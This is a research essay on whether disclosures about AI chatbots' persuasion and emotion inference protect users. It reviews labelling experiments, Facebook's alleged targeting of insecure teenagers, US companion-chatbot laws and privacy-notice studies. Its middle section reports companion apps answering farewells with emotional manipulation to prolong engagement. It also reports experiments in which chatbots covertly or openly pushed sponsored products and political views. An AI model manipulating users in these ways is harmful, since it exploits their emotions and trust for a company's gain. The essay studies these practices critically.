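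Part of the improvement in the first experiment may be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored each woman's judgements against the test's classification of her as an extravert or an introvert. Women who had seen their result knew this classification, while the others had to guess it. This advantage cannot explain why women who took the test without seeing their result also improved. In real advertising, the company's classification also matters, even if it is wrong, so showing people what the system has inferred about their emotions might help them in a similar way.

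Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether the women who recognised targeting were harder to persuade. A later experiment on shopping suggests that people can recognise targeting and still be persuaded. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search page and 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade them.

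In another group, participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. Accuracy at identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, but 55.5% of people still chose one, a fall of 5.7 percentage points that was not significant. Unlike the pop-up results, this result rules out a large benefit, because a rough 95% interval for the fall runs up to about 12 points, less than a third of the 39-point gap between the persuasive chatbot and the search page.

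Salvi and colleagues also let people swap their book for $1, once before and once after learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored. After this fuller disclosure, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third, in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, so something in the later explanation affected them in a way that the labels had not. Most people who had kept their book before the explanation still kept it afterwards.

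The labels would have cost a seller few sales. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasion, only 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book. A seller would therefore do better by persuading openly with a label than by hiding the persuasion, so a duty to label would give sellers little reason to stop.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Revealing a chatbot's intent to persuade had a much larger effect than revealing that it was an AI in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. Telling people prominently that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference, and their views shifted by 13.1 points. Views shifted by 6.3 points in a third group, who were also told that the chatbot intended to persuade them and what instructions it had.

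This is the strongest evidence in this area that disclosure can weaken persuasion. Salvi and colleagues also warned people that the chatbot would promote certain products, but the warning had a much smaller effect. One possible reason is that people guard their political views more closely than their choice of a free book. Another is that a "Sponsored" label shows who benefits but not how the chatbot has been told to behave. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

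The EU's notice duty does not require a deployer to reveal that it uses people's estimated emotions to sell them something. A notice limited to the legal minimum is therefore more like the disclosure that made no difference than the one that halved the shift.

However, if the chatbot gave someone accurate reasons to change their mind, a warning might lead them to dismiss good arguments. A smaller shift in opinion therefore does not show that the warning protected people. A researcher would also need to know whether they ended up with better-founded views.

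None of these experiments matched a message to the person's mood. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) comes closest, with language models that adapt their persuasion to hidden physiological signals. It separates how persuasive people find a message from how much their attitudes change, because earlier studies found that the two often diverge. In conversations about giving to charity, for example, changing a chatbot's emotional language altered people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. No experiment yet seems to have compared responses to mood-matched advertisements with and without a warning that a system had inferred the person's mood.

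### Facebook and insecure teenagers

The best-known allegation of emotion-based advertising dates from 2017, when the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document. According to The Conversation, the document described an analysis of 6.4 million young people in school, university and work, and claimed it was possible to tell when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure".

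Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, used anonymous and aggregated data, and was never used to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review process.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook until 2017, contradicted this under oath in April 2025. She told US senators that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this information with advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). She said that when a girl deleted a selfie, it was treated as a good moment to show her a beauty product. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she added that such targeting was widespread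 throughout her years at the company. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has dismissed her memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations about its executives.

Internal messages partly support her account. Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted an exchange in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or feelings. The deputy chief privacy officer answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." Grassley wrote that the public denial therefore appeared misleading. The exchange shows that staff doubted they could rule the practice out, but not how often advertisers used it or whether it worked.

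The teenagers never received a notice, so nobody knows how they would have responded. Being told that a company thought they felt worthless might have upset the teenagers the notice was meant to protect. The notice might have affected the company more than the teenagers. Wynn-Williams wrote that she could not recall executives showing concern for the teenagers' wellbeing, but that they worried about the public finding out. Leslie John, a researcher on the art gallery experiment, told The Intercept that firms have a reason not to reveal practices that people find unsavoury.

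A company with that disincentive could easily find a gentler description. Facebook's explanations of its advertisements already referred to users' activity on the site, such as the pages they had liked. Deleting a selfie is also activity on the site, so a company could truthfully use the same description for an advertisement aimed at an insecure teenager. Article 50(3) would not prevent this, because deleting a photograph is not biometric data.

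## Companion chatbots and reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Companion chatbots can get far more information about a user's mood than Facebook would have had for targeting an insecure teenager, because users often tell them how they feel. Facebook would have had to guess from signs such as a deleted selfie. Companion chatbots are conversational AI products designed or used for continuing social or emotional relationships, so they include a general assistant like ChatGPT when someone treats it as a friend. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a Pew survey which found that 14% of US adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

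American states have responded with laws that require companies to remind users they are not talking to a human. Most users seem to know this already, so the effect of the reminder is unclear.

### How a chatbot picks up a mood from text

Some chatbots use a separate classifier that gives each message a label, such as "sad", and passes the label to the part of the system that chooses a reply. JCOTS lists this kind of sentiment analysis among the techniques companion products often use.

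A large language model can also respond to a user's mood without a separate step to infer it. It predicts likely next words from the conversation so far. After "She left in March and I still can't sleep", a sympathetic reply is more probable than a joke because the model was trained on many such exchanges. The user's mood changes the reply, but the software never produces a mood score that the user could ask to see.

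Many companions also store details from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input. If a user mentions a divorce on Monday, the companion may ask on Friday how they are coping. According to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law's definition of a companion covers systems that retain information from earlier interactions, ask unprompted emotion-based questions and sustain a dialogue about personal issues.

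*Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) warns that adapting to a user's mood can exploit them as well as comfort them. Goodbyes are a well-documented example. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research, co-written by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, in which many companion apps answered a farewell with emotional manipulation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the researchers had people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, choose a goodbye message and receive a randomly assigned type of reply. One reply was "You're leaving already?", and another had the companion grab the user by the arm. Some of these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. A company needs little emotion inference to do this, because software can recognise a goodbye much more easily than it can diagnose loneliness.

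### Two different things to disclose

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is different from telling them that it estimates their feelings from what they write. Someone may know they are talking to an AI and still not realise that a message about loneliness will shape what the chatbot says next week.

American lawmakers have concentrated on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare the state laws passed so far, and their comparison includes no duty to tell users that a chatbot is estimating their emotions. In the EU, the required notice of emotion recognition does not cover text, which leaves the general duties of data protection law. No law seems to require a specific notice, in the chat itself, that software is inferring a person's mood from what they type. The nearest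 equivalent is the requirement in some states that companies publish a suicide-prevention protocol on their websites, where anyone who finds the page can learn that the company looks for signs of crisis.

Such a notice would be hard to write well. A company with a mood classifier could describe it in a sentence. But if the notice also covered implicit inference, every chatbot built on a language model would have to carry it, and users would learn nothing about which products to avoid. Users would benefit more from knowing whether the company records their moods, and whether it uses them to prolong conversations or sell things. The persuasion experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests the same, since people became harder to persuade only when they learned what the chatbot had been instructed to do.

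A disclosure could also say that the chatbot has no feelings of its own. One version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required companies to state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Some commentators quote this as the law, but the enacted text does not include it. The difference matters if disclosures might distress users, because "you are not communicating with a human" is much milder than a statement that your companion cannot feel anything for you.

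### What the laws make a user see

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The table lists the messages. Its New York entry comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025), and its California entries come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee and LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

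| Law | Who gets the message | What it tells them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All companion users | They are not communicating with a human | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| California SB 243, since January 2026 | All users, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human | The chatbot is artificial and not human | No set interval |
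| California SB 243, extra duty | Users the company knows are minors | They are talking to AI, and later that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, after the initial disclosure |
| Hawaii, in force, and nine other states from 2027 | Users generally, with stricter rules for minors in several states | They are talking to AI | Varies from the start of a conversation to repeated or constant display |

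Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test for adults, and suggests that companies disclose anyway to avoid being sued. The EU's separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has a similar gap, because it may not apply where this is obvious, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. A company could then argue that it owes no disclosure because its users already know.

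The length of the intervals affects whether regular users see reminders at all. A New Yorker who spends two and a half hours with a companion every evening sees one notice a day and never gets a reminder in the middle of a conversation. A Californian adult with the same habit may never see a notice. A Californian teenager gets a break reminder only after three hours, and only if the company knows their age. Someone who opens the app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time also spends more than three hours on it, but it is unclear whether those visits count as one "continuing" interaction.

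JCOTS has suggested that Virginia require a permanent on-screen notice and a break reminder every two hours, for adults as well as minors. The New Yorker in the example would see that reminder once an evening. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill that includes AI disclosures and three-hour break reminders for minors, but no federal chatbot law was in force when JCOTS reported in August. More state laws are likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

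China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and would have made companies assess users' emotions and dependence on the service. Final rules can differ from a draft, so these requirements may not match what Chinese users now see.

### New York's limits on features for minors

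New York has since gone beyond reminders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill known as S9051B on 28 October 2026, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18. The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers some obvious dangers, such as content that promotes suicide or encourages a child to keep secrets. Several of the other restrictions concern the emotional relationship itself. For a minor, a chatbot may not:

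- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it experiences human emotions;
- claim a personal relationship with the user, or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comment on them beyond a direct response to a prompt;
- use information about the user's health, well-being or personal life from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.

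The law restricts a chatbot from building on an inference about a child's mood, either by raising the child's feelings unasked or by drawing on something the child confided last week. It does not prohibit the inference itself, so a chatbot can still detect sadness in a message and answer gently, provided it sticks to what the child wrote. This protects children without requiring them to notice or understand anything, which is a large advantage over a reminder every three hours.

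The law also covers many products not sold as companions, because its definition includes generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators may offer the restricted features only to users they have verified as adults. Entering an adult's date of birth is not enough, because a user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. An adult who refuses an age check will therefore get the children's version.

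Some of the objections are serious. Brinsa cites a privacy think tank's example in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law might not allow the chatbot to use the earlier message to warn the child. It is also unclear whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could restrict tutoring tools and raises concerns about free speech. Companies could face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and one bad reply might count as a violation because the definition covers a feature that misbehaves "at any point" in an interaction.

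Another California law, SB 1119, is more flexible. Brinsa says it generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* adds that it requires age assurance and default settings that only a parent can change. This flexibility makes the law easier to comply with, but it also gives companies more room to decide what counts as reasonable.

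### Laws that require a chatbot to look for distress

All twelve state laws also require companies to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to refer that user to help. Under New York's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, the referral might be to a crisis hotline or text line. Because these duties apply to typed messages, the laws in effect require a kind of emotion inference, without requiring anyone to disclose it in the chat.

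Detecting suicidal ideation takes hardly any inference when a user writes "I want to kill myself", but considerably more when they write "everyone would be better off". ZwillGen, a US law firm, notes that California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and thinks simple keyword filters will probably not be enough. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Companies can hardly do that without some record of a user's earlier distress. Several laws extend detection to other problems, such as severe emotional crises and eating disorders.

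False alarms are unavoidable when a crisis is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a real sign of suicidal thinking, and the software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. That many false alarms is tolerable if the chatbot only shows a hotline number, but not if it ends the conversation or calls the police.

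New York's two laws may conflict here. The new law restricts the use of well-being information from earlier sessions, but a teenager's mood can decline over several weeks without any single alarming message. The new law expressly leaves the 2025 law in place, so the duty to detect suicidal thoughts remains, but a cautious company might look at each session separately and miss the decline.

Telling users about the monitoring would reassure some of them, but it might also lead others to stop mentioning suicide to the only listener they trust. The companion laws do not require companies to find out which reaction is more common.

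### What people do when they know it is a machine

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as well as proficient workers. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

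That result is a poor guide to companion chatbots today. In 2019, customers who answered the telephone had good reason to expect a person, so the disclosure gave them new information. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's July 2026 experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group mistakenly remembered seeing one.

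The participants who got a label saw it on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout, and 97.8% recalled it afterwards. The label made practically no difference to how warmly they felt about the chatbot, with any effect smaller than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Warmth after a few messages is the closest that a large trial of an AI label has come to measuring attachment, though the two are not the same.

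Telling people about the chatbot's persuasive instructions made them rate it about 5 points colder, but they wrote slightly more messages than people without a disclosure (3.4 against 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation. Participants had to complete two rounds before they could continue, so the experiment could not show whether a disclosure would stop people from starting a chat. The results do suggest that a disclosure can weaken a chatbot's influence without reducing the time people spend with it.

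The evidence on how much people confide is contradictory. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. But their messages to D12 were more emotional, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Which label led people to confide more therefore depends on whether confiding is measured by how much they wrote or by how strongly they expressed their feelings.

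*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) reports a survey in which people who saw AI as clearly non-human, but similar to themselves in structure, had 11.35 times the baseline group's odds of confiding deeply in it. If 5% of the baseline group had confided deeply, for example, that would correspond to about 37% of the other group. But the researchers acknowledge that confiding in an AI may have led people to see it as more like themselves, so the survey cannot show that seeing AI as non-human causes people to open up. The experiment has the better design, but it covered only 22 people in a first, short conversation, so it provides little evidence about people who have talked to the same companion for a year.

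People may also value support less once they know it came from a machine, but still benefit from it. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 110 people discussed a personal concern with a counselling chatbot, which half of them believed was human. When the researchers told these people it was a chatbot, their average rating of the support fell from 7.12 to 6.61, close to the 6.34 given by those who had known from the start. Those who had known still reported less stress after the chat (5.91) than before it (6.45), although some of that drop may have come from putting the problem into words.

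None of these experiments tested a recurring reminder. *Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closer, with a browser extension that showed warnings about risks while people used ChatGPT or Claude. Participants saw the warnings for about a week, which the researchers compared with another week. Any changes may therefore have come from differences in the tasks people brought to the chatbot, or from knowing that the study was about risk. The researchers did not establish whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and a week was too short to show whether people would keep reading the warnings once they were used to them.

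No randomised trial seems to have tested the reminders that New York or California requires on people with an established companion chatbot, so the reminders' effects on time spent, attachment and distress are unknown.

### Why a reminder might still help

New York state lawmaker Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it as human anyway. He says a reminder interrupts this process before they become attached.

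The experiment with Sam and D12 gives this argument some support. Participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot, yet a human name and introduction still changed how they behaved. If a label can affect people who do not believe it, a reminder might also affect users who already know their companion is artificial.

Reminders may also matter more for confused users. JCOTS describes cases of "delusional spirals", in which people lose touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Young children may not clearly understand what a chatbot is. Both groups differ from the adults in the persuasion experiment, nearly all of whom could say what they had been talking to.

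Unlike a statement that the chatbot is a machine, a suggestion to take a break gives people something to do. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) recommends pauses that become more frequent as use escalates, and occasional questions about how the companion fits into the user's wider social life. In a Neuroscience News report on chatbot addiction, researchers say that reminders in the chat could help, but one of them, Shen, warns that companies' recent guardrails against emotional reliance are not enough. For users who had become attached, building relationships with real people reduced dependence most. A reminder cannot provide those relationships, though it might prompt someone to phone a friend.

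### Why a reminder might harm isolated users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders could be useless or even harmful. Campos-Castillo explains the argument in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

They first point out that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots, cites earlier work in which users became attached while fully understanding that the system was artificial. This is good evidence for their point but weaker evidence about reminders, for the reason the Sam experiment suggests.

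They also argue that reminders could increase dependence. UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports Campos-Castillo's view that users open up more readily to a chatbot because they know it is not a person and will not tease them or tell the whole school. If a reminder reassures them of this, they may confide more, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. Each step is plausible, and the survey on deep disclosure fits the first one, but nobody has shown that a reminder starts this process.

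Reminders might also cause distress. People can draw comfort from a companion and feel sad that it is not a person, which the two researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote to an AI, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. The participant felt this way without a reminder, so a notice every three hours would have given them no new information but could have kept bringing the thought back.

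The most alarming possibility is that a reminder could lead someone with no other companion to want to "join" the chatbot in its own world by dying. Campos-Castillo mentions two teenagers who died after regular conversations with chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community that tries to move to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that community led to risky use of chatbots or whether other distress led to both. This is a reason to test reminders carefully on people at risk, but it does not show that a reminder has ever had this effect.

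The two researchers want to keep reminders and want research on their wording and timing. A notice at the start of the day is less likely to hurt than one that interrupts a user who has just described a bereavement. But a company can avoid sending a reminder at such a moment only if its software recognises distress, so a gentler reminder would require more emotion inference.

### The users missing from the trials

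The trials have mostly studied people with little at stake. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited British adults from a paid research website for one short conversation about policy. Participants in the safety-nudge trial were paid Americans who already used ChatGPT or Claude and could install a browser extension. Neither trial selected people who were lonely or in crisis. The evidence about teenagers comes largely from online posts.

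Even trials of companion chatbots can miss the heaviest users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion, or play games over 21 days. It found no overall effect on their social lives, but people who wanted more social connection came to see the chatbot as more human. Participants started using Replika because researchers asked them to, which is different from choosing it after losing a partner.

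Surveys can reach those users but cannot isolate the effect of a reminder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for a year. Sustained companionship predicted less time with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But people may turn to a companion because their friendships are already fading, and the survey measured human contact with a single question about the past week.

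Rare harms would be especially hard to detect. If one heavy user in 1,000 had a suicidal crisis in a given month, and reminders raised this to 1.5 in 1,000, a trial would need about 78,000 heavy users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Academic researchers cannot recruit that many, but the largest companies could vary the wording and timing of reminders among their existing users. Independent researchers could check the results, and the trial could have a rule for stopping early if people came to harm.

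If the nine state laws due in 2027 start on different dates, researchers could also compare changes in use between states where reminders have begun and states where they have not. They would need usage data that companies now keep private. They would also have to separate the effect of the reminders from that of the crisis protocols and protections for minors, which are mostly in the same laws.

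## Privacy notices, app labels and permission prompts

Researchers have hardly tested the reminders that chatbot companies must show, but they have studied privacy notices for many years. They have hidden absurd terms in notices, reworded them, delayed them and turned them into ratings, then recorded what people did. Most of these notices concerned data that people typed in or left behind while browsing. Emotion inference often uses data that people reveal without deciding to, such as tone of voice, and this limits how far the results apply to it.

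### Who reads the terms

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 students join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A quick-join button let students accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Under those terms, NameDrop would share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment. About 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

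In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. One new clause, which is close to emotion inference, allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone and record at any time, without further notice. This time 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. When the researchers asked about concerns afterwards, one of the 500 participants mentioned the camera and microphone, and four mentioned a clause that required users to hand over a kidney.

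Some participants may have noticed the kidney clause without typing a concern about it, and some may have taken it for a joke. Counting refusals gives a more generous estimate of how many noticed, but even if all 83 people who rejected the terms of service did so because of the clause, 83% of participants still accepted it. Participants also had little reason to read carefully, because the researchers had told them that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards.

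Real customers do not seem to read more. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites research that tracked American households' browsing and found that only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement.

People don't reliably report how much they read. In a companion survey, the older participants reported spending more than 16 minutes on the privacy policy when they joined Facebook. In the experiment, participants who opened NameDrop's policy spent a median of 24 seconds on it. A regulator that surveyed customers about whether they had read a notice of emotion inference could therefore greatly overestimate how many had.

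### Whether plainer wording helps

A common response is to make notices shorter and clearer. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested this with a survey about risky sexual behaviour, which respondents believed would help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw either one of six versions of the same privacy disclosure or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions ranged from one that followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles and concrete examples, to one that followed none.

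The clearest version of the privacy policy stated that the researchers would sell respondents' answers and give them to insurance companies. Even so, simplifying the policy had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what rights they thought they had. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents were pleased with the policy, and people who saw a blank screen were satisfied too.

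Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure does not work, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data to avoid suspicion of bias. The study's setting may still have made a null result more likely, because people who agree to answer questions about their sex lives for an apparently medical project have probably decided to trust it.

Another experiment, by Kugler and Strahilevitz, is closer to emotion inference because it concerned software that analyses faces and private messages. The University of Chicago Law School reports that 1,441 American users read extracts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition or Google's automated analysis of emails. Some extracts were vague and others explicit. Participants seemed to read them closely, but the level of detail had no measurable effect on their views. Many thought they had already authorised practices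 they considered "highly intrusive". If a company started to describe its emotion inference precisely, few users might therefore object, even among those who disliked it.

The Behavioural Insights Team's guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), is less negative than Ben-Shahar and Chilton. It lists simpler language, shorter terms, summary tables and icons as techniques with mixed evidence.

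Slowing people down may help more than rewording the notice. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*) asked 293 parents of young children to review a learning website's privacy policy. They then took a six-question quiz and needed five correct answers to pass.

| Format of the policy | Passed at the first attempt | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
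| Plain text | 17% | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | 19% |
| Highlighted, with short explanations | 21% | 41% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 42% | 31% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 31% | 25% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections, with explanations | 15% | 44% |

Parents spent a median of 10 seconds on the plain text and 70 seconds on the slides, each of which stayed up for at least five seconds. The pass rates differed significantly overall, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the slides and the timed sections with explanations differed reliably from each other. The last two rows are also hard to explain. Up to the first quiz, those formats differed only in the explanations, which seem to have halved the pass rate. Either the extra text distracted people or groups of about 50 are too small to give stable results. The slides are promising, but requiring them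 would be premature. Most parents who saw them still failed, and across all formats the pass rate was 12% for people with a high-school education and 32% for those with a graduate degree.

Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented. Ma and colleagues conclude that a click can record agreement from people who have not shown that they understand. But 31 of the 32 parents who passed under the same formats (97%) also consented, so understanding the policy made no visible difference to the decision. Consenting may have been reasonable, since the site taught the alphabet and simple sums, and little depended on the choice. Still, a regulator should not assume that people will refuse more often once they understand a notice.

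### A delay of fifteen seconds

People sometimes react to a simple notice. Acquisti (2013) described an experiment on this in a talk, *What will a future without secrets look like?* Researchers asked students sensitive questions about their behaviour on campus, such as whether they had ever cheated in an exam. The researchers told one group that only other students would see the answers, and another that faculty would too. The first group was much more likely to disclose.

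The researchers then repeated the experiment with a 15-second pause between the notice and the questions, and the two groups disclosed the same amount. Fifteen seconds is hardly long enough to forget who would read the answers, so the students had probably just stopped thinking about the notice.

In his doctoral thesis, *Uninformed Consent*, Adjerid (2018) concludes that simple notices can reduce how much people disclose, but that small, common changes can alter or remove this effect. In a separate experiment, the effect depended on whether the protection seemed better or worse by comparison, even though the actual risk was the same. A company could exploit this by first describing a very intrusive policy and then announcing a slightly milder one.

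Most notices of emotion inference would come well over 15 seconds before the behaviour they might affect. A caller might hear the message, then wait ten minutes on hold before getting angry. A parent might read a notice while setting up a toy that the child talks to for two years. The EU's rule requires notice by the first exposure but sets no earliest time, so neither delay would breach it. A just-in-time notice, which appears when software collects or uses the data, would shorten the gap. It suits a single event, such as the start of a video interview. A wearable that analyses its owner's heartbeat all day would have to interrupt constantly or rely on the owner to remember an earlier notice.

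### Privacy ratings for shoppers

Privacy information has a larger effect when it helps people choose between sellers. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues had people in Pittsburgh buy batteries and a sex toy from real websites with their own credit cards. Participants used a search engine that could mark a seller with up to four green boxes. One group knew that the boxes rated the seller's privacy practices, a second thought they rated accessibility for disabled people, and a third saw no boxes. Everyone received a fixed sum and kept what they did not spend, so choosing a more expensive seller cost them money.

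*Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (INFORMS, 2011), from the journal that published the final study, gives the study's results. Among people who saw the privacy ratings, shown as boxes, 47.4% bought their batteries from the high-privacy site, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no boxes. For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3% and 0%. People who saw the ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for batteries from sellers with better privacy, a premium of roughly 4% on products that cost about $15 on average. The boxes alone cannot explain the result, because people who thought the boxes rated accessibility bought batteries from the high-privacy site significantly less often than those who saw them as privacy ratings.

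Tsai and colleagues chose participants who were concerned about privacy, so the effect on the general public would probably be smaller. Even in this group, more than half of the people who saw the ratings bought their batteries elsewhere. But some participants did change their behaviour, at some cost to themselves, and this plausibly protected them. The conditions were as favourable as those for the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, because the search engine summarised each privacy policy as a rating and showed it next to the price, and another seller was one click away.

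Small obstacles to seeing privacy information make people much less likely to choose privacy. Svirsky (2025) offered people a choice between keeping their Facebook profile private and receiving 50 cents. When the screen showed this trade-off directly, 67% chose privacy. When they had to click to see which option was private, only 40% did, although the click was free. During a scandal, more people clicked and the share choosing privacy rose to 58%, but 40 days later it had fallen to 46%. News coverage of a company's emotion inference might likewise make people pay attention to its notices for a few weeks.

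### Consent banners and default settings

Studies of consent screens have changed the options and how they appear, whereas the experiments on wording and timing changed what people knew or had in mind. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie banners on a live German website with more than 80,000 visitors. People interacted most with banners at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes raised acceptance considerably. When the boxes started empty, hardly anyone ticked them all.

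These visitors used the same site and held the same opinions about tracking, so the differences came largely from the design. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of what people want. If a company reports that most of its customers agreed to emotion analysis, the figure may mainly reflect which box the company ticked by default.

*Reconsidering Privacy Choices* describes an online experiment that compared defaults with active choice, where people must accept or refuse before they can continue. Participants decided whether to log in, which would link sensitive answers to their personal information. Significantly fewer logged in when they had to choose, or when the default was not to log in, than when the default was to log in. Repetition strengthened the effect of the defaults, although the researchers had expected people to resist them better with practice. If people see a consent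 screen for emotion inference every week, most of them may end up accepting the default.

A simple model shows why the screen can matter more than the information. Let r be the share of people who would refuse emotion analysis if someone asked them plainly, and e the chance that a person changes a setting already chosen for them. The share of people who avoid the analysis is then:

- r × e if the analysis is on by default;
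- r if people face a fair active choice;
- 1 − (1 − r) × e if the analysis is off by default.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that r is 60% and e is 10%. The three designs then protect 6%, 60% and 96% of people. An information campaign that raised r to 90% would increase the first figure only to 9%, whereas an active choice would increase it to 60% without a campaign. Information could have a larger effect if it also raised e by showing people where the setting is. The 96% includes many people who would have been happy with the analysis, which is a drawback if the analysis helps them.

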